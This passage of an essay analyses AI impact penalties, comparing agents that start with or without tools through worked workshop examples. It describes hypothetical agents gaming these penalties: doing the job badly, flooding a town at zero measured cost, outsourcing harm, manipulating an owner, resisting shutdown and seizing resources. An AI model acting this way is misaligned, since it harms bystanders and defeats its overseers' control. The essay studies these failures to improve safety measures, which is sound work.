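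So a baseline that removes all offsetting also removes the useful kind. The Sushi and Vase experiments had favoured the stepwise baseline, but in the 2020 paper Krakovna and colleagues recommended the initial one. In their view, an agent should offset an effect only if the effect isn't part of the task. Opening the door is only a means of getting to the store, so the agent should close it afterwards. Rescuing the vase from the belt is the task, so the agent should not undo the rescue. By this test, the bracket agent should take its machine apart because the machine, like the open door, is only a means to an end. The machine's owner might disagree, having paid for the steel.

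Vika proposed using the task reward to preserve the result. An agent that earns a reward in every state where the vase is whole, rather than once for lifting it off the belt, has no reason to put it back on the belt. The designer could also restart the baseline from the current state whenever the agent earns a task reward. In the workshop, the machine would count as a deviation until the agent finished its first bracket, and as normal equipment after that.

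Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to rewarding the finished state. A reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also be high enough to make the agent ignore side effects of staying in that state. Many tasks have no single finished state because they give reward gradually. And an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing the task has a reason to resist being switched off. They propose instead to draw a causal graph of the task and forbid the agent to undo anything that follows from its completion. The machine comes before the bracket in the graph, so this rule would not protect it. They leave open how to extend the idea to tasks without a clear goal.

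I think the door and the red light are strong evidence against relying on the stepwise baseline alone.

 
They involve nothing exotic, and the agent fails at each because its penalty works exactly as designed.

### When somebody else would do the job anyway

Other agents are part of the baseline too, and some of them may be about to do the same work. Stuart Armstrong noticed that two AIs sharing a task will each count their own impact as close to zero, however large their joint effect, if either would take over the whole task when the other did nothing. Each can work out that its own inaction would change almost nothing, because the other would do nearly the same things.

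Suppose two agents share the bare floor, and each would build the machine if the other didn't. The machine is there after 20 steps even if one of them does nothing, so under the initial inaction baseline each agent's penalty falls from 7.2 to 0. A single agent could get the same result by building a backup in one task and relying on it in the next.

The backup may be the people in charge. Armstrong and Levinstein remark that if the start signal failed, the designers would probably try again, so the "world without the AI" would soon contain the AI.

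A supplier can have the same effect, though less reliably. Suppose there is an even chance that the owner will have a finished machine delivered by step 20 if the agent does nothing. Each auxiliary goal is then worth 0.505 on average in the baseline, and the penalty for building the machine is 0.78 instead of 7.2. If the chance is 90%, the penalty is about 0.10. The agent estimates these chances itself, so if it is too optimistic about the supplier, its own work will look harmless.

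The result also depends on when we take the average. If we work out the penalty separately for each case, it is 0 when the supplier would have delivered and 7.2 when it wouldn't, for an average of 3.6. Krakovna and colleagues favour this approach in the 2020 paper. In their example, a person walks into a room and has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should let the vase break if the person would have knocked it over, and avoid breaking it otherwise, so it needs to compare the outcome with what would have happened on that particular occasion. Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to do this outside a simulator. Lindner and colleagues lean towards comparing probabilities instead, because in a chaotic world any two particular histories soon differ in many ways that don't matter.

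To handle several AIs, Armstrong and Levinstein propose making each one indifferent to whether the others exist. If each agent on the floor assumes that the other is idle, each incurs the full penalty of 7.2. But this fails when each agent's contribution is useless without the other's. If one agent builds the motor and the other builds the frame, each can assume that its own part will never be useful, and both penalties are close to zero.

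Armstrong and Levinstein make deliberate use of this effect. In their example, two AIs aim a laser that can deflect an asteroid from Earth, with one calculating the horizontal aim and the other the vertical. Each assumes that the other is off, so that the laser will miss whatever it answers, but together their answers aim the laser correctly and save the Earth. The scheme breaks down if the AIs are robots that can see each other, because each must then act on an assumption it knows is false. Armstrong and Levinstein also call their indifference rule a patch for one problem, with no guarantee that there aren't others.

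### When others depend on the agent

The car on the winding road has the opposite problem. Nobody else will steer, so a no-op leads to a crash. The crash would spill the coffee anyway, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling it. Switching to the initial inaction baseline doesn't necessarily help. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that takes over from a human driver while the car is moving, so doing nothing from the start also ends in a crash.

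Suppose a workshop has a furnace that the agent must tend at every step, and a single lapse burns the shop down. Each auxiliary goal is worth 0.9 while the shop stands. A no-op causes the fire, which lowers each value to 0.109 rather than zero because the agent could rebuild. A measure that penalizes only losses relative to the no-op therefore doesn't penalize any damage that leaves these values above 0.109.

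A two-sided measure penalizes gains as well as losses, so the agent incurs a penalty of 7.2 at every step for keeping the shop in good order and none for letting it burn. If it damages the equipment enough to lower each value to 0.5, the penalty drops to 3.6. The agent therefore has an incentive to do its job badly, and that incentive grows with the value of the shop.

Researchers disagree about whether this is a flaw in the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues say in the 2020 paper that the baseline should represent what happens by default, which need not be safe. They argue that it is meant to filter out events the agent didn't cause, and that any bad results of inaction aren't side effects of the agent's actions. Lindner and colleagues say that the baseline should be a safe policy. The first view seems right for an agent that nobody relies on. It is much less convincing once the agent is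 in control, because people have stopped making other arrangements.

### A default policy instead of the no-op

The obvious fix is to replace the no-op with a sensible default action. Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road for the car, and the default for the shop might be tending the furnace and touching nothing else. Each auxiliary goal in the shop is then worth 0.9 in the baseline, so tending the furnace incurs no penalty, while damage that lowers the values to 0.5 incurs a penalty of 0.44.

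Somebody has to write the default, however, and Krakovna and colleagues warn that it is hard to define one without reference to the task. Lindner and colleagues consider asking experts to design a policy known to be safe, but say this takes time and isn't always possible. They regard designing safe baselines for tasks that need continuous control as an open problem.

In a comment on Vika's post, Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy to stand in for inaction, so that it would reflect what normally happens. The penalty would then limit how far a more capable agent departs from the simple one. This might save the experts some work, but the simple policy would carry over whatever habits it learned, good or bad. Turner also liked the idea of comparing each outcome with the present state instead of a default. But an agent that is running, and could stay running, would then incur a heavy penalty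 for letting anyone switch it off.

A default policy also determines which equipment the agent can use without penalty. If the default in the shop is to order steel from the usual supplier whenever the rack is empty, ordering steel counts as having no impact. If the default on the bare floor is to do what a competent machinist would do, that may well include buying a drill press, in which case the agent can buy one without penalty. A broad enough default would let the agent acquire and use the whole workshop without penalty.

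This gives whoever runs the agent a reason to choose a convenient default. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* uses a comparison of this kind to price an agent's actions, and it has the parties fix the default in a contract beforehand. The default for each action is the available alternative that serves the same intent and commits the agent to the least in the outside world. The operator can't switch to a different default after seeing the price, but the parties still have to agree in advance on the least committing way to get a bracket. In the shop, that is probably to use the machine that is already there. On the bare floor, they would have to decide whether it means building a machine, buying one or asking the shop next door.

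## Whose abilities the measure counts

Suppose a cleaning robot breaks its owner's vase. The only vase shop in town sells to account holders, and the robot has an account but the owner doesn't. By the earlier calculation for a shop three steps away, the robot's penalty under relative reachability is 0.14. If we put the owner's abilities into the same formula, the penalty is 0.5, because the owner can't buy another vase. (These figures, and the others below for vases, machines and rivers, are derived from the published formulas.)

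An agent-indexed measure gives the first figure. A *human-indexed* measure, which counts what one or more people could do, gives the second. A *feature-based* measure compares a list of facts about the world instead of counting anyone's abilities. One such fact is the air pressure in Dhaka, which is Armstrong and Levinstein's example, and another could be that a vase on the table is whole.

Naiff and Goel suggest, as one way to score such a list,

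$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_i \big|\phi_i(s_t) - \phi_i(s'_t)\big|\Big],$$

where $\phi_i(s)$ is the value of fact $i$ in state $s$. Let the vase count as 1 when it is whole and 0 when it is broken. Breaking it then scores 1, with or without a shop. Under the initial inaction baseline, the score stays at 1 until somebody puts a whole vase back on the table, so the robot has to replace the vase and can't just leave the pieces on the floor because it *could* replace it.

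With the maximum, however, a robot that has broken the vase can smash the windows without adding to its penalty if every fact lies between 0 and 1. Averaging over the list avoids this, but then one broken vase barely changes an average over a billion facts.

The owner's penalty of 0.5 applies only if the robot won't help. If the owner can ask the robot to buy a vase, and asking takes one step, a whole vase is four steps away and the penalty falls to 0.17. If the robot has an even chance of agreeing, the penalty is 0.34. A helpful robot is therefore part of the owner's infrastructure. This makes a penalty based on a human's abilities harder to calculate, because it depends on the robot's future behaviour, which the penalty is supposed to influence.

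An agent-indexed measure can also be too strict. If the owner keeps a spare vase in a locked cupboard one step away, the owner's penalty is 0.05, but a robot with no key and no account still gets a penalty of 0.5.

*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024) gives a more everyday example, in which a robot chef in a shared student kitchen shouldn't finish the milk if others might need some later. If the chef can have more milk delivered by the afternoon, using it all barely affects its own cooking but leaves none for a student who comes down for breakfast.

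### Access without ownership

The formulas for the agent's abilities have no term for ownership. They take a maximum over everything the agent could do, so if the agent can order steel, it doesn't matter who owns the warehouse. A credit line, a service account or a neighbour who always lends out a drill therefore counts as infrastructure, just like a drill on the bench. A drill that somebody bought for the agent but then locked away in another city does not count.

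In the earlier example, where a supplier sells the finished machine, closing the account would incur a penalty of 0.70, even though nothing on the workshop floor would move. A feature-based measure would penalize the closure only if the account were on its list of features.

Access to a resource matters most when people have to share it. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) describes a small world with one factory and one key. Two artificial agents each need a hammer, some wood and the key to make a box, and each loses a point for every step. If the first agent leaves with the key, it scores −24 and the second scores −123, because the second can't finish. Returning the key on the way out lowers the first agent's score by one point, to −25, and raises the second's to −33.

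The first agent loses one point by returning the key, which spares the second a loss of 90. An agent that adds the other's reward to its own, multiplied by some weight, returns the key if that weight is above 1/90. If the weight is above 1, it lets the other agent use the key first. Alamdari and colleagues contrast this with measures that count only the agent's own future abilities. An agent that keeps the key can still get into the factory, so those measures don't penalise it for doing so.

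We can try the same thing in the workshop, assuming the agent and the owner each need one step to make any part with the machine, and 20 more if they have to build a machine first. Both have the same goals and a discount of 0.9. The last column averages over ten listed facts, including whether there is a machine on the floor.

| What the agent does | Change in the agent's goals | Change in the owner's goals | Feature-based penalty |
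|---|---|---|---|
| Builds the machine and shares it | +0.79 | +0.79 | 0.1 |
| Builds the machine and keeps the only key | +0.79 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Takes away the owner's key to an existing machine | 0 | −0.79 | 0 |
| Gives up its own key to an existing machine | −0.79 | 0 | 0 |

Attainable utility penalises gains and losses in the agent's abilities equally, so it penalises the agent as much for giving up a key as for building the machine, and not at all for locking the owner out. Penalising only gains would remove the penalty for giving up the key, but the lockout would still score zero. A measure based on humans' abilities penalises the agent for the lockout, but not for building a machine that only it can use. Some people would worry about that more than about anything else in the table.

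### Damage the agent never meets

Suppose the workshop's drain carries cutting oil into a river and kills the fish at a village downstream. In Turner's 2018 version of attainable utility, the auxiliary goals are defined over the agent's own actions and observations. If the spill changes nothing the agent could ever observe, the attainable value of every goal stays the same and the penalty is zero, however many goals the designer includes.

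If the agent could travel to the village, the result depends on how long the journey takes. At a discount of 0.9, a single reward of 1 that takes 100 steps to reach is worth only 0.00003, so losing it hardly affects the measure. If the agent had a van and could get there in ten steps, the reward would be worth 0.35, although the villagers would lose the same amount in both cases.

Relative reachability can do better if its states describe the whole world. The fish are alive in the baseline without the agent's help, so their death makes some states unreachable even if the agent never goes to the village. The same is true of attainable utility if its goals score complete states of the world. In both cases, though, the agent's model has to include the river. The auxiliary goal in SafeLife was based on what the agent had seen near it, so it could easily have left out damage further away.

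A list of facts can include the river wherever the agent is, but it is hard to decide how much each fact should count. Naiff and Goel discuss an AI that realises its actions have very slightly unbalanced the Earth and will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. If impact were measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be trivial by comparison. They conclude that the measure has to reflect what people care about, but impact penalties were supposed to work without that information.

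### Why Turner still measures the agent

Turner agrees that impact depends on who is affected. On this account, an event is a big deal for an agent if it changes the agent's ability to get what it wants. A flood that covers a forest makes survival harder for deer and easier for fish. The effect depends on an agent's goals, position, knowledge and capabilities, which include its equipment. Hills full of ore don't help a settler whose tools can't dig it out. Rearranging stars that nobody can ever reach would be an enormous physical change, but Turner thinks it wouldn't matter to us. Measuring impact with lists of physical facts therefore seems mistaken to Turner.

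Turner measures the agent's prospects rather than ours because of what he calls the catastrophic convergence conjecture. According to this conjecture, if an agent has goals that conflict with ours, the best plans for those goals tend to be catastrophic because they involve gaining power. If that is right, designers can prevent catastrophes by penalising the agent for becoming more powerful, without knowing what people want or even who is nearby.

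The machine with only one key shows the appeal of counting the agent's abilities. The machine's owner has lost nothing so far, but the agent is in a much better position to take something later. A measure based on human abilities would register this change only if it also predicted what the agent would do with the machine.

The conjecture is about catastrophes, and Turner accepts that an agent could do serious harm without gaining power. For example, an assistant scored on whether its patient falls ill could get a perfect score by killing the patient. Somebody would probably then switch the assistant off, so its power would fall.

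Turner has also said that the idealised version of attainable utility doesn't directly penalise power the agent gains for its user. An agent that equips one firm to ruin all its competitors might therefore have a low score, if the agent's own abilities don't grow. Naiff and Goel point out that limits on an agent's own gains in ability can miss capacity that the agent doesn't control.

In later work on whether people can correct an AI, Turner did turn to human abilities. An AI is *non-obstructive* for a set of goals if, for every goal $P$ in the set,

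$$V_P^{\text{human}}(\text{on}) \ge V_P^{\text{human}}(\text{off}).$$

$V_P^{\text{human}}$ is how well a person who wanted $P$ would do, with the AI switched on or off. It assumes the plan the person would actually follow, which may be far from the best one. The same AI can therefore obstruct a beginner and leave an expert unaffected. Taking away a drill press, for example, matters less to an owner who has three more and knows how to use them. Turner offered this condition as a way of thinking about AI systems rather than something to program, because nobody can write down what a person would do for every possible goal.

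### Measuring human power

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) try to define a measure of human power that a machine could compute. They want a robot's main aim to be increasing human power, so their measure replaces the task reward rather than limiting how the robot pursues it. In a revised version, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), they derive most of the formulas from axioms and point out that relative reachability and attainable utility are both defined from the agent's perspective.

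In the 2026 version, the power of person $h$ in state $s$ is

$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_h^g(s)^2,$$

where $C_h^g(s)$ is the chance that $h$ achieves goal $g$, discounted for delay. The goals are possible states of affairs, and the robot doesn't try to guess which of them the person wants. (The exponent can be any number above 1, but 2 is the value Heitzig and Potham prefer.)

Somebody who can achieve any one of eight goals for certain has 3 bits of power. The measure squares the chance of achieving each goal, which gives more weight to reliability. A choice between two certain outcomes is worth 1 bit, but a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, is worth 0.

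Suppose a workshop owner has eight possible parts to make, plus one goal that the present state already satisfies. The owner has 2.90 bits of power with the machine and 0.13 on the bare floor. Having to ask the robot for each part adds a step and lowers the first figure to 2.64. A robot that aims to increase the owner's power would therefore have reason to build the machine and share it, whereas attainable utility penalises the robot for building it.

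The full objective adds up human power over time, so it can count the power that the family in the earlier example loses during its afternoon on the pavement while an agent rebuilds the house.

The objective also combines people's power in a way that protects those who have least. At the 2025 setting, if one person's power falls from 1 bit to 0, no gain for one other person who already has 1 bit can make up for it. A robot therefore couldn't justify taking one owner's last choice by giving a neighbour a bigger workshop.

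Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in a small gridworld where a locked door separates a person from part of the board. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go, but in all five training runs it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way. An agent with an attainable utility penalty might have left the key alone, since the key also gives the agent access to more of the board. This is a nice demonstration, but it has only one person, one door and no competing task, so it leaves out most of the hard cases.

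### When the assistant counts only one person

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, tested how an assistant that helps one person affects a bystander. They generated 400 layouts on a 5 by 5 grid, 100 for each of four levels of assistant ability. They measured the bystander's influence by how much the bystander's actions affected the state of the grid three steps later. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander had less influence than with an assistant that acted at random.

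| What the assistant could do | Assistant maximised the user's influence | Assistant inferred the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

These results are fairly close to the missing experiment on equipment, although the layouts also differed between levels and no assistant had an impact penalty. More ability didn't always mean more harm. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant that can move any box has more ways to help the user without obstructing anyone. When the assistant could freeze the bystander, the result depended almost entirely on the assistant's objective. They think the assistant that inferred the user's goal treated the bystander's movements as noise, which freezing removed.

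Using a random assistant as the baseline affects the figures. In one layout, the bystander starts in a corner behind a box, and the assistant never moves the box because the user has no reason to go to that corner. A random assistant would sometimes move it, so leaving it in place counts as a loss for the bystander. The loss would be zero if the baseline were an assistant that did nothing.

Yang and colleagues also argue that reachability measures can miss this kind of loss, because a state may stay accessible only through other agents' actions while the bystander's own actions make less and less difference. They tried an assistant that gave the user and the bystander equal weight. In the 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced the bystander's influence, the new one increased it in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned less reward, and there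 is no obvious way to choose the weights.

### Difficulties with counting people

The choice of weights can change what the agent does. In another example from Alamdari and colleagues, somebody loses 20 points whenever anyone walks through their garden. An agent that gives this person a weight of 1 walks around the garden, but with a weight of 10 it also gives up 50 points to put up a fence, so a third party has to walk around too. Different people's rewards may also be on very different scales, and Alamdari and colleagues have no general method for comparing them.

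Naiff and Goel suggest a cautious rule that avoids some of this by treating an act as high impact if it is high impact for anyone. They expect people to agree more about what is impactful than about what is good. But the rule could make an agent very passive in a crowded place. In a puzzle by Alamdari and colleagues, several agents share a doll, and moving it would bring it closer to most of them. An agent that counts only losses won't move it, because that would make things worse for one of the others.

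Power may not have a single scale. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals. For example, a machine shop and a recording studio give their owners different abilities, and which owner has more power depends on the goals we count. This is a problem for agent-indexed measures, and it seems worse for human-indexed ones because they require this comparison for many people.

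More equipment doesn't always mean more power either, because people make mistakes. Heitzig and Potham calculate the ideal number of options for someone who sometimes picks the wrong one. If the person is about seven times as likely to pick the right option as any particular wrong one, the ideal number is about six. A robot equipping a workshop on this basis would stop well short of sixty machines. But it would need to know how error-prone the owner was, and Heitzig and Potham warn that a convenient but inaccurate model of people could lead to wishful thinking.

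The robot may also become too important to the people it helps. Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot with a pause button and a destroy button, either of which it can disable. In most cases it disables the destroy button, because people would permanently lose its help if they pressed it. It usually leaves the pause button working, but not if people would press it too often or rely too much on the robot. Well-meant help could thus give the robot a reason to resist control. As one remedy, they suggest making the robot plan as if there were a small chance it would start acting at random or even against human power. It would then have a reason to leave people able to manage without it.

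They also admit that the robot could gain more power than the people it serves. For instance, it might share all its research findings but be the only one able to understand them. A human-indexed measure doesn't penalise this as long as nobody loses anything. I find it hard to accept such a measure as complete protection, for the same reason as with the machine that has only one key.

A design can combine the approaches. Nayebi makes preserving people's access to the off switch a separate objective that takes priority over low impact. Protecting one human ability is much easier than measuring all of them, and it requires no list of human goals. But an owner who can switch the agent off may still not have a key to the machine.

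## The same task from a well-equipped start and from a bare one

The agent on the bare floor and the agent in the shop make identical brackets, but attainable utility scores them very differently. Five premises lead to this result:

1. The task needs certain means, such as a machine that cuts and drills steel.
2. From a bare start, the agent has to make or acquire those means.
3. The means also serve many other goals.
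4. Making them therefore changes attainable utility a great deal.
5. Where the means already exist, using them changes attainable utility very little.

If all five are true, the same bracket has a high measured impact from a bare start and a low one from a well-equipped start. (No paper sets out the argument in this form. It is a derivation, as are the figures below for machines, steel, strawberries and floods.)

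The premises hold in the earlier machine example, where building the machine raised the value of each auxiliary goal by 0.79 and using it didn't change those values. But few workshops are like the one in that example, where one machine makes every part, the agent has no other way to make a bracket, and the steel never runs out.

### How far the argument carries

Most tasks don't need one particular machine. Suppose the bare agent could file the bracket by hand, which takes 30 steps instead of 21 and leaves nothing useful behind. If none of the auxiliary goals involves a bracket, filing has no impact. Under the stepwise baseline, the agent still builds the machine when the penalty is light, because it gets the bracket sooner, but it files the bracket by hand once the weight $\lambda$ is above about 0.31. Designers would want a penalty to work this way. A bare start leads to a high score only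 if the methods that add little to the agent's abilities are missing or far too slow.

The agent may not have to make the machine itself either. If it has an account at the right supplier, buying one incurs a penalty of only 0.09. But then its start isn't bare, because the account already puts every part two steps away. The second premise is true by definition when the start is completely bare, and most real situations fall between completely bare and well equipped. An empty office with an internet connection and a company credit card is very well equipped, though it may look bare.

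Some tools serve hardly any other goals. The jig that makes only brackets added 0.079 to the penalty if one auxiliary goal in ten involved brackets, and nothing if none did. But narrow tools often require general ones. To make the jig, the agent needs something that cuts steel, and afterwards it still has that tool and what it learned. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) treat technology, including techniques for turning one resource into another, as a resource like any other.

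The usual formula for attainable utility doesn't count know-how, because it takes the best of all policies, including ones the agent hasn't discovered. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, illustrate the problem with a lottery. Some policy would have you pick the winning ticket, but it seems wrong to conclude that you have the power to win. They suggest a variant that counts only the policies an agent knows about. Suppose the bare agent knows a 40-step way to build the machine and then works out the 20-step way. This discovery doesn't change the values under the usual formula, but under the variant it raises each one from 0.01 to 0.11 before the agent has cut any steel.

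The fourth premise depends on the measure. Relative reachability sets every gain to zero, so building the machine adds nothing to the penalty and the argument fails. Turner complained similarly in *Towards a New Impact Measure* that relative reachability doesn't seem to impede instrumental convergence. Even with attainable utility, the gain is only 0.08 if the discount factor is 0.996.

The gain also depends on what the agent already has. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) states that, in general, extra options can't lower the best value an agent can attain, as long as the old options remain available and don't become harder to use. But a resource may add nothing if the alternatives are good enough. If the shop agent builds a second, identical machine, each part is still one step away, so the penalty is zero. Building that machine on the bare floor has a penalty of 0.79.

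Using existing equipment has little impact only if there is material and time to spare. When the agent made its bracket from the last bar in the rack, the penalty was 0.37. Suppose the shop agent starts a job that ties up the machine for ten steps and can't be interrupted. Every other part is then eleven steps away instead of one, so each value falls from 0.9 to 0.31. The penalty is 0.59, three-quarters of the penalty for building the machine.

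An order can also prompt someone else to build something. Suppose the rack is empty, steel takes five steps to arrive, and the shop agent places an order so large that the supplier opens a depot next door. Steel now arrives in one step, which raises each value from 0.53 to 0.81. The gain of 0.28 is about three times the penalty for buying a whole machine. If the supplier instead builds a new steelworks at the other end of the country and delivery times stay the same, the penalty is zero, even though the order caused far more construction.

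The argument therefore works for two-sided measures of the agent's own abilities if the means are general, the agent can't easily do without them, and the equipped shop has spare stock and capacity. It also treats building the machine and making the bracket as separate acts. An agent might build the machine, make the bracket and then take the machine apart, leaving little changed. Turner listed such cases as an open question in 2018, noting that some low-impact plans begin with high-impact steps.

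### Two strawberries and a town full of pink cars

Yudkowsky's strawberry problem, in which an AI must put two identical strawberries on a plate "and do nothing else", assumes a bare start. Naiff and Goel explain that success would show the AI to be powerful, because the task is far beyond present technology. It would also show the AI to be steerable, because it did what somebody asked, and safe, because it did nothing harmful along the way.

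To copy a strawberry cell by cell, an AI in a laboratory with a working cell copier would only have to press a button, and its success would not show how powerful it is. Without a copier, the AI would have to develop one, and that machine could probably also copy other fruit and, with some adjustment, human tissue.

Suppose the copier takes 200 steps to build and one to use, and the discount factor is 0.99. For each goal the copier serves, building it raises the attainable value from 0.13 to 0.99. If it serves half the auxiliary goals, the penalty is 0.43. In the laboratory that already has a copier, making the strawberries incurs no penalty.

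A penalty heavy enough to stop the AI from building general-purpose machines would leave the plate empty. If the penalty counted only losses, the AI could build the copier, which many people would say violates "nothing else".

One option is to read "nothing else" as a condition on the final state of the world. With the initial inaction baseline, the AI would then have a reason to dismantle the copier once the strawberries were on the plate. But it would still know how to build another, so the world would have gained an AI that can copy living cells. The person who set the task would have to decide whether this counts as something else, since the formula doesn't determine it.

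When the task is painting cars pink, more of the impact comes from the result. Turner's 2018 post treats painting cars pink as low impact and filling the universe with pink cars as high impact, because the latter would leave hardly anything else possible. Painting every car in one town leaves the agent with nearly all its options, though the owners may object.

An agent with accounts at the town's paint shops can book the cars in to be painted pink, which keeps the shops busy for a month. An agent that starts with nothing needs paint, spray guns and premises, or the self-replicating nanomachines from the earlier example. These methods all turn the cars pink but have very different side effects. An impact measure that includes car colours in its list of facts adds the same amount for the colour change whichever method the agent uses.

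So an agent that starts without the means to do a task has the impact of getting them as well as the impact of the result. Getting the means accounts for nearly all the impact of the strawberry task, and a copier already in the laboratory removes that impact. Equipment can remove only part of the impact of the car task.

Turner's post quotes a worry that an AI could paint one car pink and then behave strangely because it is trying as hard as possible to reduce its remaining impact to zero. Better equipment may add to this problem by giving the agent more ways to try. Turner suspected that trying so hard would itself have an impact, because thinking uses energy, but labelled this part of the post heavy speculation.

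### Using power the agent already has

A lower penalty doesn't necessarily mean less danger. Suppose the shop gets its electricity from a hydroelectric plant above a town, and the shop agent has the password to the plant's controls. Opening every sluice gate would give the machine enough extra power to finish an order early, but it would also flood the town. The penalty would be zero because the agent could still make the next part in one step after finishing the order, so its abilities wouldn't have changed. The agent on the bare floor incurs a penalty of 0.79 for building a machine that makes hinges.

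The penalty could count the flood if it used goals or states that cover the town, but the problems of distance and description that arose with the polluted river would apply here too. One of Turner's two other defences is *intent verification*, which gives a penalty of 1.01 to any action that doesn't make the agent's own goal more attainable than doing nothing. This would stop a flood that didn't help the agent's goal, but it wouldn't stop this one, because opening the gates helps with the order.

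The other defence is that people would switch off an agent that flooded a town. If shutdown is certain, each value falls from 0.9 to zero, so the penalty is 0.9. Turner therefore expected agents to take great care not to affect their chances of being shut down. To strengthen this incentive, Turner suggested that designers commit to leaving an agent on until its planning period ends, unless they see it behave badly or it reports that a built-in safety rule has stopped it from acting. But Turner noted that an agent might still do small harmful things if it was almost sure nobody would find out. If there is a one in ten chance that anyone traces the flood to the agent, the penalty is 0.09, the same as for buying a machine from the supplier.

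In a list of open questions, Turner says that an agent with a badly mistaken model of the world might misjudge its own impact. Turner thought that it probably couldn't do much harm, "assuming we don't initially put the agent near means of great impact". The shop agent does start near such means, and it doesn't need a mistaken model to do harm, because it can predict the flood perfectly and still calculate a penalty of zero.

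The condition also conflicts with the easiest way to get a low score. Designers can remove the bare agent's penalty for acquiring tools by supplying them beforehand, but each tool may also bring the agent closer to means of great impact. A drill press adds little risk, but an agent that starts with the controls of a power plant no longer has to take the step that the penalty was supposed to discourage.

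Attainable utility works much better as a limit on gaining power than on using it. Using power changes the score only if the agent gives something up, such as its last steel, the machine's time or its chance of staying switched on. A bomb works once, so setting it off lowers the value of every auxiliary goal that needs a bomb, but the agent can use a password repeatedly without giving it up.

Harm can also disappear from the score because someone else does the harmful part of the job. Suppose smelting steel fouls the yard, which then takes five steps to clean before anyone can work there. If an agent with a machine smelts its own steel, each value falls from 0.9 to 0.53, a penalty of 0.37. If it orders the same steel from a supplier who has plenty more, its penalty is zero, but the supplier's yard is fouled instead. Part of the difference between the two starts may therefore be impact that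 has shifted to someone else.

We don't usually hold someone who buys a steel bar responsible for the state of the mill, and mills have their own regulators. This is a fair defence of the lower score when the agent would have bought the steel anyway, but a weaker one when the penalty gives the agent a reason to outsource the very work that does damage.

Naiff and Goel note that an agent could get around a limit on its own abilities by persuading a human to act for it, without creating a helper. Suppose the bare agent persuades the owner to build the machine, keep the only key and make brackets on request. The agent gets its bracket, but its ability to get hinges and gears doesn't change. If no auxiliary goal involves brackets, the penalty is zero. The arrangement might be sensible or manipulative, depending on how the agent persuaded the owner.

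By contrast, some harmless work gets a high penalty. Suppose a village asks an agent to set up a workshop for general use. The purpose of the task is to build the machine, but the penalty is 0.79 if the agent can use it too. Any job that involves building something widely useful could raise a similar problem. The agent could avoid the penalty by making sure that only the villagers can operate the machine, which seems a reasonable requirement. But if the agent has to test the machine before handing it over, it needs temporary access, and the stepwise baseline penalises it both for gaining access and for giving it up.

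### Does a bare start give an agent more reason to seek resources?

So far the agents have sought equipment only because they needed it for a bracket. But according to many arguments about AI risk, agents will seek resources whatever their goals are. If so, the bare agent may be more dangerous than its task suggests, because it has more left to acquire.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a simple model in which the world consists of separate regions and the agent starts with a stock of resources, which determines what it can do in each region. Some actions yield new resources. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region and picks the strategy with the highest total.

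Their main results concern *cheap lunches*, their term for ways of acting in one region that yield new resources without permanently using up any the agent already has. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to make but return it later. If a cheap lunch is compatible with an optimal strategy and the agent doesn't care what happens in that region, at least one optimal strategy takes resources from the region.

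A stronger result gives conditions under which the agent is certain to take them. Let $u$ be the best result the agent can get in the other regions without new resources from this one, and let $\Delta u$ be the most that the state of this region matters to it. Suppose a cheap lunch here would supply what the agent needs to get a result elsewhere worth $U$. If

$$U > u + \Delta u,$$

then every optimal strategy takes resources from the region.

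The agent's starting stock enters through $u$. Say a bracket is worth 1, a scrapyard next door contains everything needed for the machine, and the agent cares about the scrapyard by at most 0.5. The bare agent can't make a bracket without the scrapyard, so $u$ is 0. Since 1 is more than 0.5, it strips the yard. The shop agent can already make the bracket, so $u$ is 1 and no result can exceed 1.5. (This application is a derivation.)

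For a task with a definite end, a bare start gives the agent more reason to take things. If the goal is instead to make as many brackets as possible, both agents may strip the yard. The better-equipped one could even do so sooner, because some ways of gaining resources require resources up front.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the point with a *Bit Universe*, in which each region is a row of bits. The agent wants as many ones as possible, though it may value some regions more than others. It can burn a bit, permanently ruining it, to get a unit of energy, or use a unit of energy to turn a zero into a one.

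Suppose the agent doesn't care about a region of 100 bits, and the regions it does care about contain 150 zeros. If it starts without energy, it burns at least 99 of the 100 bits. If we extend the original example to agents that start with energy, one with 120 units needs to burn only 30 bits, and one with 150 needs to burn none.

An agent that doesn't need the bits may still burn them, because once it has all the ones it wants, it is indifferent between burning the rest of the region and leaving it alone. Even a tiny impact penalty would break this tie. For an agent that does need the bits, the penalty has to outweigh what the agent gains by burning them. This is probably the best reason to equip an agent before giving it a limited task, since a light penalty is then enough to discourage it from acquiring more than it needs.

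A bare agent has more reason to seek resources than a well-equipped one, but is less able to seize them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares predict that agents will trade with people only as long as trade brings in more than force would, so a weak agent has more reason to trade. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) models an AI that spends resources to become more powerful and can then take everything from anyone less powerful than itself. It must first take enough from weak people to gain the power to take from strong ones. An AI that starts with more resources could presumably skip some of these early stages.

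Turner, Smith and colleagues take a different approach that doesn't treat resources as a separate quantity. They define the agent's power in a state $s$ as

$$\text{POWER}(s, \gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\, \mathbb{E}_R\big[V_R(s) - R(s)\big],$$

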